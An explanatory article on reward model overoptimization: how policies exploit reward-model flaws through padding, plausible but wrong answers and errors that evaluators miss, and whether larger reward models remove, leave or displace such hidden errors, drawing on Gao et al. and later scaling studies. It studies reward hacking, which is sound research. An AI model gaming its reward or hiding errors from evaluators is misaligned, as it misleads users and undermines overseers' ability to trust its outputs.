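# Does scaling reward models remove overoptimization or make it subtler?

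## Reward models, overoptimization and the three possible effects of scale

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, an estimate of how much a person would like that answer. Developers build reward models because people are too slow and expensive to grade every answer a language model produces during training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that made reward models common, has three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train the reward model to predict those choices. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers score higher.

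A reward model's score is only a proxy for quality. Under enough optimization, the score can keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. A larger reward model predicts human choices better, so it may well fix this problem, or it may fix only the part that people can see.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons because people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The paper gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent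 source. The second reply wins, and that choice becomes one label in the training data, with no record of the reason for it. The winning reply is more up to date, but it is also longer, more polite and more cautious, and the reward model has to learn from thousands of such pairs which of these properties earned the preference.

The standard way to turn choices into scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

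P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is much larger when the network confidently favors the answer the person rejected than when it narrowly favors it. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and a score of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

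Developers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and attaching a small output layer that produces a single number (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A "larger reward model" is one with a bigger underlying language model. Some developers instead use a judge, a language model that gives its verdict as text. A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before giving the verdict.

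### Optimizing against the score

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one without changing the policy. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to adjust the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. After many rounds, the policy produces in one try the kind of answer that best-of-n would have to search for among many samples.

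Both methods carry the policy away from where it started, and researchers measure how far with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take the answers that the optimized policy now tends to write, ask how many times more probable each has become than it was at the start, and average the logarithm of that ratio. The result is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers that it would once hardly ever have written. Most RLHF training subtracts a multiple of this number from the score, so that the policy maximizes

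average score − τ × KL divergence from the starting policy

where a larger τ means a shorter leash. The reason for the leash is that the reward model learned from a limited range of answers, and its scores deserve less trust outside that range.

For best-of-n, the policy's divergence from the original model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.6 for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Many papers treat this expression as the exact divergence, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. In one of their examples, the original model can give just two answers, each half the time, and the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7, however many samples are drawn. The formula is close to the exact divergence when each possible answer is very improbable, as with long texts, and n is not too large.

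Neither method has to identify a flaw in the reward model to exploit it. As Wahi (2026) stresses in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, keeping whatever scores well is enough. A larger search also finds rarer flaws. Suppose one answer in a thousand triggers an error that earns it the top score. The chance of drawing at least one such answer is about 1% with 10 samples and 63% with 1,000.

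### Visible and subtle exploits

Reward hacking occurs when an answer earns its score through a flaw in the scorer rather than by doing the task well. When such answers multiply, they can lead to overoptimization, in which the average score keeps rising while average quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures the resulting curves. Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert explains that an overoptimized policy really has become better at raising the score, but the score was an imperfect measure from the start.

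Errors in a reward model do harm only when they rank a worse answer above a better one, among the answers that optimization can reach. A model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so best-of-n picks the same answer as it would with accurate scores.

Padding is a common example of overoptimization, and one that any reader can spot. Asked how long to boil an egg, a model praises the question, describes the nutritional merits of eggs, gives the time, and then repeats it in a summary. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) explains how this happens. Raters find complex answers hard to evaluate and take length as a sign of thoroughness. The reward model picks up the correlation, and the policy learns that adding words is an easier way to raise its reward than adding substance. Length may be a good guide to quality within the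 training data, in which case the problem starts when the reward model keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

Suppose someone asks whether to stay in an investment fund that lost 50% last year and gained 50% this year. The reply is well organized and discusses fees and risk sensibly, but it says the fund is back where it started, so patience has cost nothing, when the fund is actually down by a quarter. The advice depends on this error, and a reader who does not do the sum will approve of it. Wang and colleagues describe the general problem as answers that a scorer cannot tell apart. A valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive the same score, and optimization will favour the fabrication if it is easier to produce.

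### Three gaps between the score and the truth

A reward model learns from a finite set of comparisons, and many different scoring rules fit them about equally well. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) warns that the model can therefore learn a bad rule even if every label is correct. The padded egg answer is an error of this kind if the raters would have preferred a short reply when shown the two side by side.

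The labels, in turn, can fail to match what the same people would think on reflection. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels are not settled preferences. Annotators have to answer even where they hold no opinion, and they often form a view on the spot from whatever stands out. They also read the instructions differently. For example, "helpful" may mean informative to one and emotionally supportive to another. The argument mainly concerns questions of value, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that labels are probably sound where one answer is clearly better. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adds the problem of choice blindness. Annotators often fail to notice when an experimenter swaps the answer they chose for the one they rejected, and some even justify the choice they never made.

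Finally, considered human judgment can fail to match the truth. Careful people with plenty of time still miss errors in work that is hard to check, and they can judge only what they see. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that researchers tried to train, through human feedback, to grasp an object. The raters watched flat images, and the hand learned instead to move into their line of sight to the object, which looked the same to them as reaching for it. A second camera would have helped these raters much more than extra thought. In the fund advice example, the label was merely hasty if the rater would have caught the slip on a second reading, but the rater's considered judgment was wrong if they would have approved the advice every time.

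If all four quantities sit on one scale, the gaps add up:

score − truth = (score − label) + (label − considered judgment) + (considered judgment − truth)

Adding parameters can reduce the mismatch between score and label. A larger network can represent finer distinctions, such as between a thorough answer and a merely long one, so it can predict the raters' choices better, including on answers unlike its training examples. But the training objective doesn't reward it for correcting the raters. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the fluent fund advice to a plainer reply that gets the sum right. The Bradley–Terry penalty for that pair is smallest when the fluent reply scores about 0.85 points higher, which corresponds to a 70% probability of being preferred. The underlying language model may be able to do the sum, but scoring the correct reply higher would increase the training penalty.

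This is less of a problem for purely random rating errors, which tend to cancel over many comparisons, than for errors that many raters share, which do not. The terms in the sum can also have opposite signs. For example, if raters overrate confident answers and a small reward model is too crude to detect confidence, its failure to match the labels brings it closer to the truth. A larger reward model would learn the raters' bias and lose that advantage.

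### Removal, residue and displacement

After a policy is optimized against a reward model, a share e of its answers are wrong. A human evaluator accepts some of these wrong answers as right, and the share accepted is the evaluator's false positive rate, f. Detected errors therefore make up e × (1 − f) of all answers, and the undetected error rate is e × f. If optimizing just as hard against a larger reward model reduces detected errors, three outcomes are possible.

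| Outcome | Detected errors | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Fall | Fall |
| Residue | Fall | Stay at the same absolute rate |
| Displacement | Fall | Rise in absolute terms |

Scaling reward models could plausibly remove overoptimization if the errors raters notice and the errors they miss have common causes. A rater who misses a false step in one argument may catch a similar step in another. If that happens often enough, the labels contain usable evidence that false steps in general should score lower, and a larger reward model might learn this and apply it even to answers the rater would have wrongly approved.

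Residue is more likely if the hidden errors don't affect the labels. The larger reward model then learns to penalize only what raters penalize, including padding, so the policy loses its visible faults but makes hidden errors as often as before.

Undetected errors increase only if optimization pushes the policy toward them. The policy still gains from anything that raises its score. Once padding no longer does, the best remaining way to raise it may be to give answers that look right but are wrong, and such answers, rare at the start, would then become common. How common they become depends on where the reward model's remaining flaws are and whether the policy can reach them. Wahi makes the related point about optimization in general that a policy may move far from its starting point in directions where the scorer is accurate, while a small move can exploit a nearby flaw.

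The three outcomes differ greatly for someone who relies on the answers. Removal leaves them with fewer hidden mistakes, residue with as many as before, and displacement with more hidden mistakes and fewer visible ones to warn them. But the remaining errors can look subtler on average in all three cases. The false positive rate f always rises under residue and displacement, and it also rises under removal if detected errors fall faster than undetected ones. We therefore can't tell which outcome occurred from the impression that a model's mistakes have become harder to spot. We need the absolute rate of undetected errors, which requires a way to identify wrong answers that doesn't depend on the evaluator.

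### Subtler to people and subtler to automated judges

How subtle an error is depends on who is checking for it, and in much of the research the checker is a language model. Errors can become harder for people to detect without becoming harder for automated judges to detect, and the reverse is also possible. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that judges can reward a response made up only of punctuation, or a generic opening line such as one that introduces a chain of reasoning. No human reader would be fooled by either. The fund advice may well be the opposite case, since a judge that checks every sum will catch a mistake that many people miss. Adding a second judge may not help, because errors that a policy and its judge have come to share can carry over to judges from other model families.

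The distinction matters most where researchers treat a strong model's judgments as the ground truth. This model, called the reference judge or gold model, labels the training pairs and later grades the results, which avoids the expense of collecting human labels in bulk. Gao and colleagues used this design and say its main limitation is that it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what humans intend. Such an experiment can show that a larger reward model agrees better with its reference judge under optimization, but not whether people would notice the errors that remain, because no person reads the answers.

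## The 2022 OpenAI experiment: reward models from 3 million to 3 billion parameters

The first systematic evidence on scale and overoptimization came from OpenAI in 2022. Gao and colleagues trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, optimized against each one, and measured how far quality rose before it began to fall. A still larger reward model, the gold model, judged quality in place of human raters.

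### How the experiment worked

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions. The policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained to imitate human-written answers. It generated pairs of answers to a wide range of prompts, the gold model scored both, and the higher-scoring answer counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 comparisons this way, trained each proxy reward model on 90,000 of them, and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Two smaller models barely beat chance, so the researchers left them out.

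These labels were cleaner than human labels because the answer the gold model scored higher always won, however small the difference. Human annotators typically agree with one another only 60% to 75% of the time, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), which repeated the experiment with openly available models.

Gao and colleagues then optimized the policy against each proxy, once with best-of-n and once with reinforcement learning. They scored the resulting answers with the gold model but did not use it to select them. To make the scores comparable, they shifted them so that the starting policy averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold score of 0.5 therefore means the answers are, on average, half a standard deviation better than the starting policy's.

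Running a separate best-of-n search for every value of n would have wasted most of the samples. It is more efficient to draw one large batch of answers per prompt, rank them by proxy score, and average the gold scores of the top-ranked answers from every possible subset of n answers. OpenAI's earlier blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains this method.

### The two laws

Gold scores rose at first and later declined, while proxy scores kept climbing. Gao and colleagues plotted both against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the policy, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. Two short formulas fitted the gold scores well:

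Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the average gold score. The coefficient α describes how quickly quality improves with distance, and β describes how quickly that improvement wears off. Both must be estimated from the data separately for each optimization method.

For best-of-n, the researchers treated the upper bound log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence, which puts d at about 2.43 for 1,000 samples and 3.16 for 60,000. Beirami and colleagues later proved that the bound is accurate under a condition that, at n = 60,000, requires every possible answer to have a probability far below one in 3.6 billion. Long answers easily meet that condition, but an answer of two or three words may not. Any error affects only the horizontal axis, because the gold score at a given n doesn't depend on the KL estimate.

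Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they extended the search to n = 60,000. The evidence for the reinforcement learning law is somewhat weaker, because they chose its form after seeing all the data. They could still fit the coefficients to the early part of each curve and check the rest. This law also cannot be right very close to the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) would fix the slope, but that version extrapolated substantially worse.

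The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. The scores grew roughly in proportion to d, but the fitted curves underestimated them when d was large. This is awkward in practice because the proxy score is the one a developer can see.

The two methods also move away from the original policy at very different rates. Best-of-n searches close to that policy, and its KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning builds each change on the last one, so without a KL penalty its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. It needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the answers and to overoptimize them. KL divergence therefore can't be used to compare how far two policies have exploited a reward model unless both were optimized by the same method. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores,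 the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

### Where the peaks fall

Both laws imply a best stopping point. For best-of-n, the formula expands to αd − βd², and its slope is α − 2βd. The slope is zero at

d = α/2β, where R = α²/4β

Beyond this distance the gold score falls, and at d = α/β it is back to zero, so all that searching has produced answers no better than the first one drawn. (The caption to the paper's plot of predicted maximum scores gives α/2β, which is the position of the peak and not its height.)

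For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, which means that

d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = βd

The height follows because α − β log d equals β at the peak. The gold score then declines more gradually than for best-of-n, returning to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance rather than twice.

A worked example makes the effect of the coefficients easier to see. The numbers are invented. Suppose a small reward model has α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 under best-of-n, and a larger one has α = 0.7 and β = 0.1. The law then gives these gold scores:

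| Samples (n) | Distance (d) | Small reward model | Larger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.50 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | −0.10 | 1.21 |

With the small model, the gold score peaks at 0.45 when d = 1.5, or about 25 samples. By 1,000 samples, more than a third of that gain is lost, and by 60,000 the selected answers are worse than unselected ones. With the larger model, the gold score is still rising at 60,000 samples. It peaks at about 1.23 when d = 3.5, which would take about 570,000 samples per prompt.

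At 1,000 samples the larger model leads by 0.83. Its higher α accounts for 0.24 of this and its lower β for the other 0.59. With fewer than about six samples, α would matter more. The benefit of a reward model's resistance to overoptimization is therefore small when picking the best of four answers and becomes large when picking from thousands.

In this example, a researcher who tested the larger model only up to n = 60,000 would see no decline and might conclude that scale had removed the problem, when it had only postponed the peak. Coste and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty. They were limited to 12,500 samples per prompt, and with clean labels they found it difficult to observe overoptimization under best-of-n. It became easy to see once they flipped a quarter of the labels.

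Reinforcement learning is even more sensitive to β, because β appears inside an exponential. With α fixed at an illustrative value of 0.6, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from a distance of 7.4 to about 20 and doubles its height.

### What changed with the size of the reward model

Under best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Under reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size, so only β varied with scale. With both methods, β fell as the reward model grew. Larger reward models therefore produced higher peaks and allowed more optimization before quality declined.

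But β never reached zero, and a positive β always implies that quality peaks somewhere. Each tenfold increase in parameters lowered β by roughly the same amount. Nothing in the experiment supports extending this trend until β reaches zero and turns negative, which would mean that quality improves forever. The largest proxy was half the size of the gold model, and a trend in the logarithm of size could easily flatten out beyond the range tested.

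Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and found a similar pattern. This makes it unlikely that the result was a quirk of OpenAI's models or data. Gao and colleagues had also seen visually similar curves on WebGPT, a system that answers questions by browsing the web. They found that more preference data helped too, but gave no explicit law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias have since tried to provide one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026).

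Size might matter only because larger reward models predict the labels better. Gao and colleagues guessed that any two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and training data, and they found weak evidence for this. Results from Coste and colleagues count against relying on it for individual models. Of several 44-million-parameter reward models they trained on the same data with different random seeds, the one with the highest held-out error did not overoptimize, while others with lower error did.

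Held-out comparisons use ordinary answers from the starting policy, whereas best-of-n with 10,000 samples returns the one answer in 10,000 that the reward model scores highest. Two reward models can give similar scores to nearly all ordinary answers and very different scores to the few that a long search finds.

### Noise and unfamiliar answers

Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients through Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

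Regressional Goodhart is selection on noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team by height alone. Height and ability go together only imperfectly, so the tallest candidates will tend to be good players, but less exceptional as players than they are in height. For reward models, suppose that the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z. An answer can then score highly because it is good or because it is lucky, and picking the top scorer selects for both. If both quantities follow normal distributions, the expected gold score of an answer with proxy score x is

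E[X | X + Z = x] = E[X] + (x − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction at the end is the share of the apparent improvement that is real. If the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance, the fraction is 1/1.25, or 80%. If both scores also average zero, an answer with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold score of 1.6.

The fraction in this formula doesn't depend on x, so each further rise in the proxy score still raises expected quality, though by a smaller amount. Noise of this kind therefore can't make optimization harmful. The measured gold scores did fall, so either the noise has some other distribution or something besides noise is involved.

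The distribution of errors could matter a lot. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough relative to very large differences in quality, the highest-scoring options can get worse as their scores rise. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related result for language models. When the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, a policy can get an arbitrarily high proxy score while staying very close to the original policy and giving answers that are no better. A limit on KL divergence therefore does not prevent this.

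Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, by analyzing the scores of tens of thousands of texts and searching directly for texts with extreme scores. The results mostly pointed to light tails. These were not OpenAI's reward models, but the finding makes heavy-tailed noise a less likely explanation for the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. The formula above also requires errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this is true of real reward models.

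Gao and colleagues favour extremal Goodhart as an explanation, in which optimization pushes the policy outside the range where the proxy was reliable, as can happen with padded answers. They think β mostly measures such failures, and they interpret its decline with reward model size as a steady gain in robustness. For α, they compare the gold score's early slope with the proxy score's slope and treat the difference as the amount of selection on noise.

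This reading is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Fitting a formula with two coefficients gives two numbers however many causes are at work, and Gao and colleagues did not vary noise and unfamiliarity separately. The version of the paper they published in 2023 keeps the analysis of noise but omits the discussion of the other three mechanisms.

Causal Goodhart would be hard to spot in these curves. Suppose informative answers tend to be long, and the reward model rewards length. Selecting for length then yields longer answers that are no more informative. This would look much like noise, since part of each rise in the proxy score would bring no rise in quality. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy.

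### Larger policies, KL penalties and repeated retraining

Gao and colleagues tested whether a more capable policy finds a reward model's flaws sooner. They optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same for both policies. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

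The paper offers one possible explanation, which is that reinforcement learning may mainly reweight the answers a policy could already give. A larger policy would then start from a better range of answers but push no harder on the reward model. The paper acknowledges that two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and neither policy was large by later standards.

More surprisingly, Gao and colleagues found that varying the strength of the KL penalty, or removing it, did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence. The penalty therefore worked like stopping the training early. It did raise the proxy score at the same divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores.

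They warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. The reinforcement learning algorithm they used, proximal policy optimization, already discourages large steps away from the most recent version of the policy. This seemed to reduce overoptimization more than the explicit penalty did, and they don't know why. Results from Coste and colleagues fit the comparison with early stopping reasonably well. In their experiments, a strong penalty prevented overoptimization by itself but significantly lowered quality. When they combined the penalty with an ensemble of reward models and scored answers cautiously where the models disagreed, a penalty one-twentieth as strong was enough and didn't notably lower quality.

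Developers can also collect fresh labels as training goes on and retrain the reward model on the policy's latest answers. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment, but they worked out what their law would imply. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round, and that α and β stay the same throughout. Each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k such rounds add up to

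R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold score. This offsets the losses associated with β but not those that lower α, such as selection on noise. At a given distance, larger reward models also benefit less, because their β is lower. The formula must fail for large enough k, because log k grows without limit and no number of rounds can make answers infinitely good. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later tested repeated retraining experimentally and also found an advantage for larger reward models, with 160 million parameters consistently producing higher gold scores than 70 million.

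### Errors the gold model cannot reveal

All of these results depend on treating the gold model's score as the truth. One of the paper's examples, a riddle, shows what this assumption can hide: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, best-of-n returned "A sponge", the traditional answer. With 100 samples, it returned a description of a tornado. The 12-million-parameter proxy scored this answer much higher than "A sponge", while the gold model scored it much lower. So far, the gold model has detected ordinary overoptimization.

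With 30,000 samples, the search returned an answer about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this 0.55, against 0.48 for the sponge, so by the gold scores the longer search eventually found a better answer. Most people who know the riddle would say it had replaced the right answer with a wrong one. A plot of gold scores would show this mistake as an improvement, because the gold model itself rated the wrong answer higher. This is a single prompt, though, and Gao and colleagues note that individual prompts follow the overall trend only loosely.

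The same would happen with the mistaken fund advice if the gold model preferred it to the plainer, correct reply. A proxy that did the sum and disagreed with the gold model would count as the worse reward model.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that after optimization against a small reward model, 200 in every 1,000 answers contain an error that the gold model penalizes, and 50 contain an error that it scores as good. With a larger reward model, the 200 falls to 80, while the 50 might fall to 20 (removal), stay at 50 (residue) or rise to 90 (displacement). These labels assume that people miss the same errors as the gold model. A higher gold score is compatible with all three outcomes, because the gold model counts the errors it misses as good answers. Under displacement, these errors can themselves raise the score, as when the policy replaces a mistake that the gold model penalizes with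 one that it rewards.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge this blind spot. In the published version, they add that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The proxies and the gold model shared the GPT-3 architecture, so they may well have shared some flaws, and a flaw common to both never appears as a gap between their scores. If larger proxies shared more of the gold model's errors, part of the fall in β reflects that resemblance. The experiment can't measure how large a part. That would require having people check the optimized answers, or using tasks with known solutions.

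Gao and colleagues also advised caution about extrapolating their laws to more capable systems. They thought policies might one day be able to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the laws might then stop holding, possibly abruptly. A smooth curve fitted to weaker policies would not predict that change.

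## How far preference data limits what a reward model can support

Gao and colleagues used the same 90,000 comparisons for every reward model when they varied its size. Their curves show how much more a bigger network gets out of a fixed set of labels, but not how much there is to get. Aouad and colleagues took up that question in September 2026. They found that the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

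√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the furthest the optimized policy may move from the starting one. The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. The size of the reward model doesn't appear in the formula.

### The ceiling and its proof

The result comes from a simplified model. There is a large pool of possible answers, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given answer is relevant to a prompt with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt to come. The starting policy picks among relevant answers without regard to quality, while the optimized policy can depend on the labels in any way at all. Its average gain over the starting policy is then at most

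σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof bounds the gain twice, once by K and once by M.

The bound from K holds because the KL budget limits how far a policy can move from the starting policy. Under the starting policy, rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so excellent answers are very rare. A policy can raise its average reward only by making such answers more common, which uses up its KL budget. A standard inequality limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This limit is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). With K = 2, the average gain is at most two standard deviations, even if the policy knows every reward perfectly.

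The bound from M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Since the rewards are independent, the labels provide no information about any other answer, so its expected reward stays at the average. All of the gain must therefore come from compared answers that are relevant to the prompt, and there are at most 2pM of these on average. At best, a policy picks the top one every time. The expected maximum of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, and letting the policy also choose an average answer gives the formula above.

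This second argument holds even if the policy has access to the exact reward of every compared answer. The ceiling therefore depends on how many answers annotators looked at, and it would be no higher if they gave precise scores instead of choosing between two answers.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get close to the ceiling. M comparisons are enough to compare every pair among about √(2M) answers once. With 10,000 comparisons, this ranks 141 answers completely, and the policy can choose the highest-ranked one that fits the prompt. For large budgets, the guaranteed gain is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling.

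In this model, the gain levels off under heavy optimization but need not fall. The ideal reward model scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the labels, so a higher average score always means a higher average gold reward. A decline like the one Gao and colleagues measured would have to come from a reward model that makes poor use of its labels, for instance by giving extreme scores to answers it has little evidence about. A larger network might well correct this and remove the decline, without raising the limit that the labels set on the gain.

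### What a hundredfold increase in data buys

If a developer increases the number of comparisons, M, from 10,000 to 1,000,000, then, ignoring constants, log M grows by half and its square root grows by about 22%. Increasing the square root by another 22% would take a total of a billion comparisons.

The full formula also depends on p and σ, which nobody knows for real prompts. The table gives the ceiling in units of σ for three illustrative values of p, assuming K is large enough not to matter.

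| p | 10,000 comparisons | 1,000,000 comparisons | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.45 | 5.39 | 21% |
| 0.01 | 3.26 | 4.45 | 37% |
| 0.001 | 2.47 | 3.90 | 58% |

The rise is steeper when p is small because few of the compared answers are relevant to any one prompt, so each addition has a larger effect.

Using the extra data also takes more search. With p = 0.01, reaching the ceiling of 4.45 requires a KL budget of about 9.9, or best-of-n with about 54,000 samples per prompt. A developer who can draw only 400 samples per prompt has a KL budget of about 5 and a ceiling of 3.16 with either dataset. A developer with 10,000 comparisons gains nothing in this model from raising the KL budget much above 5.3.

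### The experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M using Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, sampled 600 answers to each, and formed 300 pairs per prompt. The datasets ranged from two prompts with 600 comparisons to all 1,000 prompts with 300,000 comparisons.

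They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with every proxy, and recorded the highest average gold score across the values of n they tried. They repeated this with policy tilting, which makes each answer more probable in proportion to the exponential of its proxy score. Tilting approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but the researchers did not train a policy.

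The peak gold scores closely followed a + b√log M, with a and b fitted separately in each setting. The curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation (R²) with clean labels and about 95% to 96% with random label noise, which changed about a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues tested noise only on the two smaller proxies.

These fits are strong evidence of steeply diminishing returns. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a straight line in M explained only 57% of the variation, and √M explained 80%. The evidence for the exact formula is weaker, because log M without the square root explained 99.0%, against 99.2% for √log M, and did very slightly better when the labels were noisy. The two are hard to tell apart because, if they match at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they never differ in between by more than about 4% of the total rise. With clean labels, √log M did fit the larger proxies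 better by a statistically significant margin. Because a and b were free parameters, the experiment tested the shape of the curve but not the height of the theoretical ceiling.

Proxies of all three sizes were trained on the same clean labels in the same order. Aouad and colleagues report that the same type of curve fits all three, but they do not quantify how much higher the larger proxies peaked. From the smallest proxy to the largest, the share of variation explained by √M dropped from 80% to 72%, while the share explained by √log M dropped only from 99% to 97%. This would happen if the larger proxies improved quickly on the first few thousand comparisons and then leveled off, though other deviations from the curve could have the same effect.

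### Scaling parameters and scaling labels

The ceiling applies to every way of using the labels, so in this setting a larger reward model cannot learn more about preferences than its comparisons contain. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion by counting bits. A reward model that learns about the designer's preferences only from a k-bit message can contain at most k bits of information about them. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so a million comparisons carry at most 125 kilobytes, however large the reward model is.

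Some of Gao and colleagues' 2022 results are consistent with preference data limiting reward models. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, whatever their size. Training four times on the same data left the gold score unchanged, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Above the 2,000-comparison threshold, larger reward models generally improved faster as data grew.

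Real reward models, however, also draw on what their underlying language models learned from text. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained several reward models on the same 26 million comparisons. Those built on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters averaged 70.9, 75.2, 77.8 and 79.3 on seven benchmarks. The one built on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters averaged 85.8. Switching from Qwen3 to Llama 3.1 at 8 billion parameters thus raised the score more than doubling the Qwen3 model from 4 to 8 billion.

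Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million comparisons derived from votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. On tests with a known right answer, such as mathematics and coding, the smallest model did not learn to generalize at all, while the largest kept improving as the data grew. Perhaps only the larger model had the knowledge to recognize why the winning answers won. On tests of subjective preference, no model improved steadily with more data. All these tests measured agreement with held-out comparisons, so they do not show how well the models would hold up under optimization.

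A developer who replaces a small reward model with a large one often changes the labels and the pretrained model at the same time. If hidden errors then become rarer, the cause could be the size, the labels or the pretrained model. Developers can isolate the effect of size by training models of different sizes from one family on identical comparisons, ideally at several values of M, as Gao and colleagues did for best-of-n.

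### Where the assumptions matter

The least realistic assumption is independence, which means that a label marking one padded answer as bad gives no information about the next padded answer. Real reward models are useful because they generalize, and the proxies in Aouad and colleagues' experiment improved on prompts and answers that weren't in their training data. The theoretical model represents generalization only through p, the chance that an answer already compared is relevant to a new prompt. The good fit therefore supports the formula more than it supports the mechanism in the proof. A larger network that generalizes better could learn more from each comparison, which the ceiling doesn't account for.

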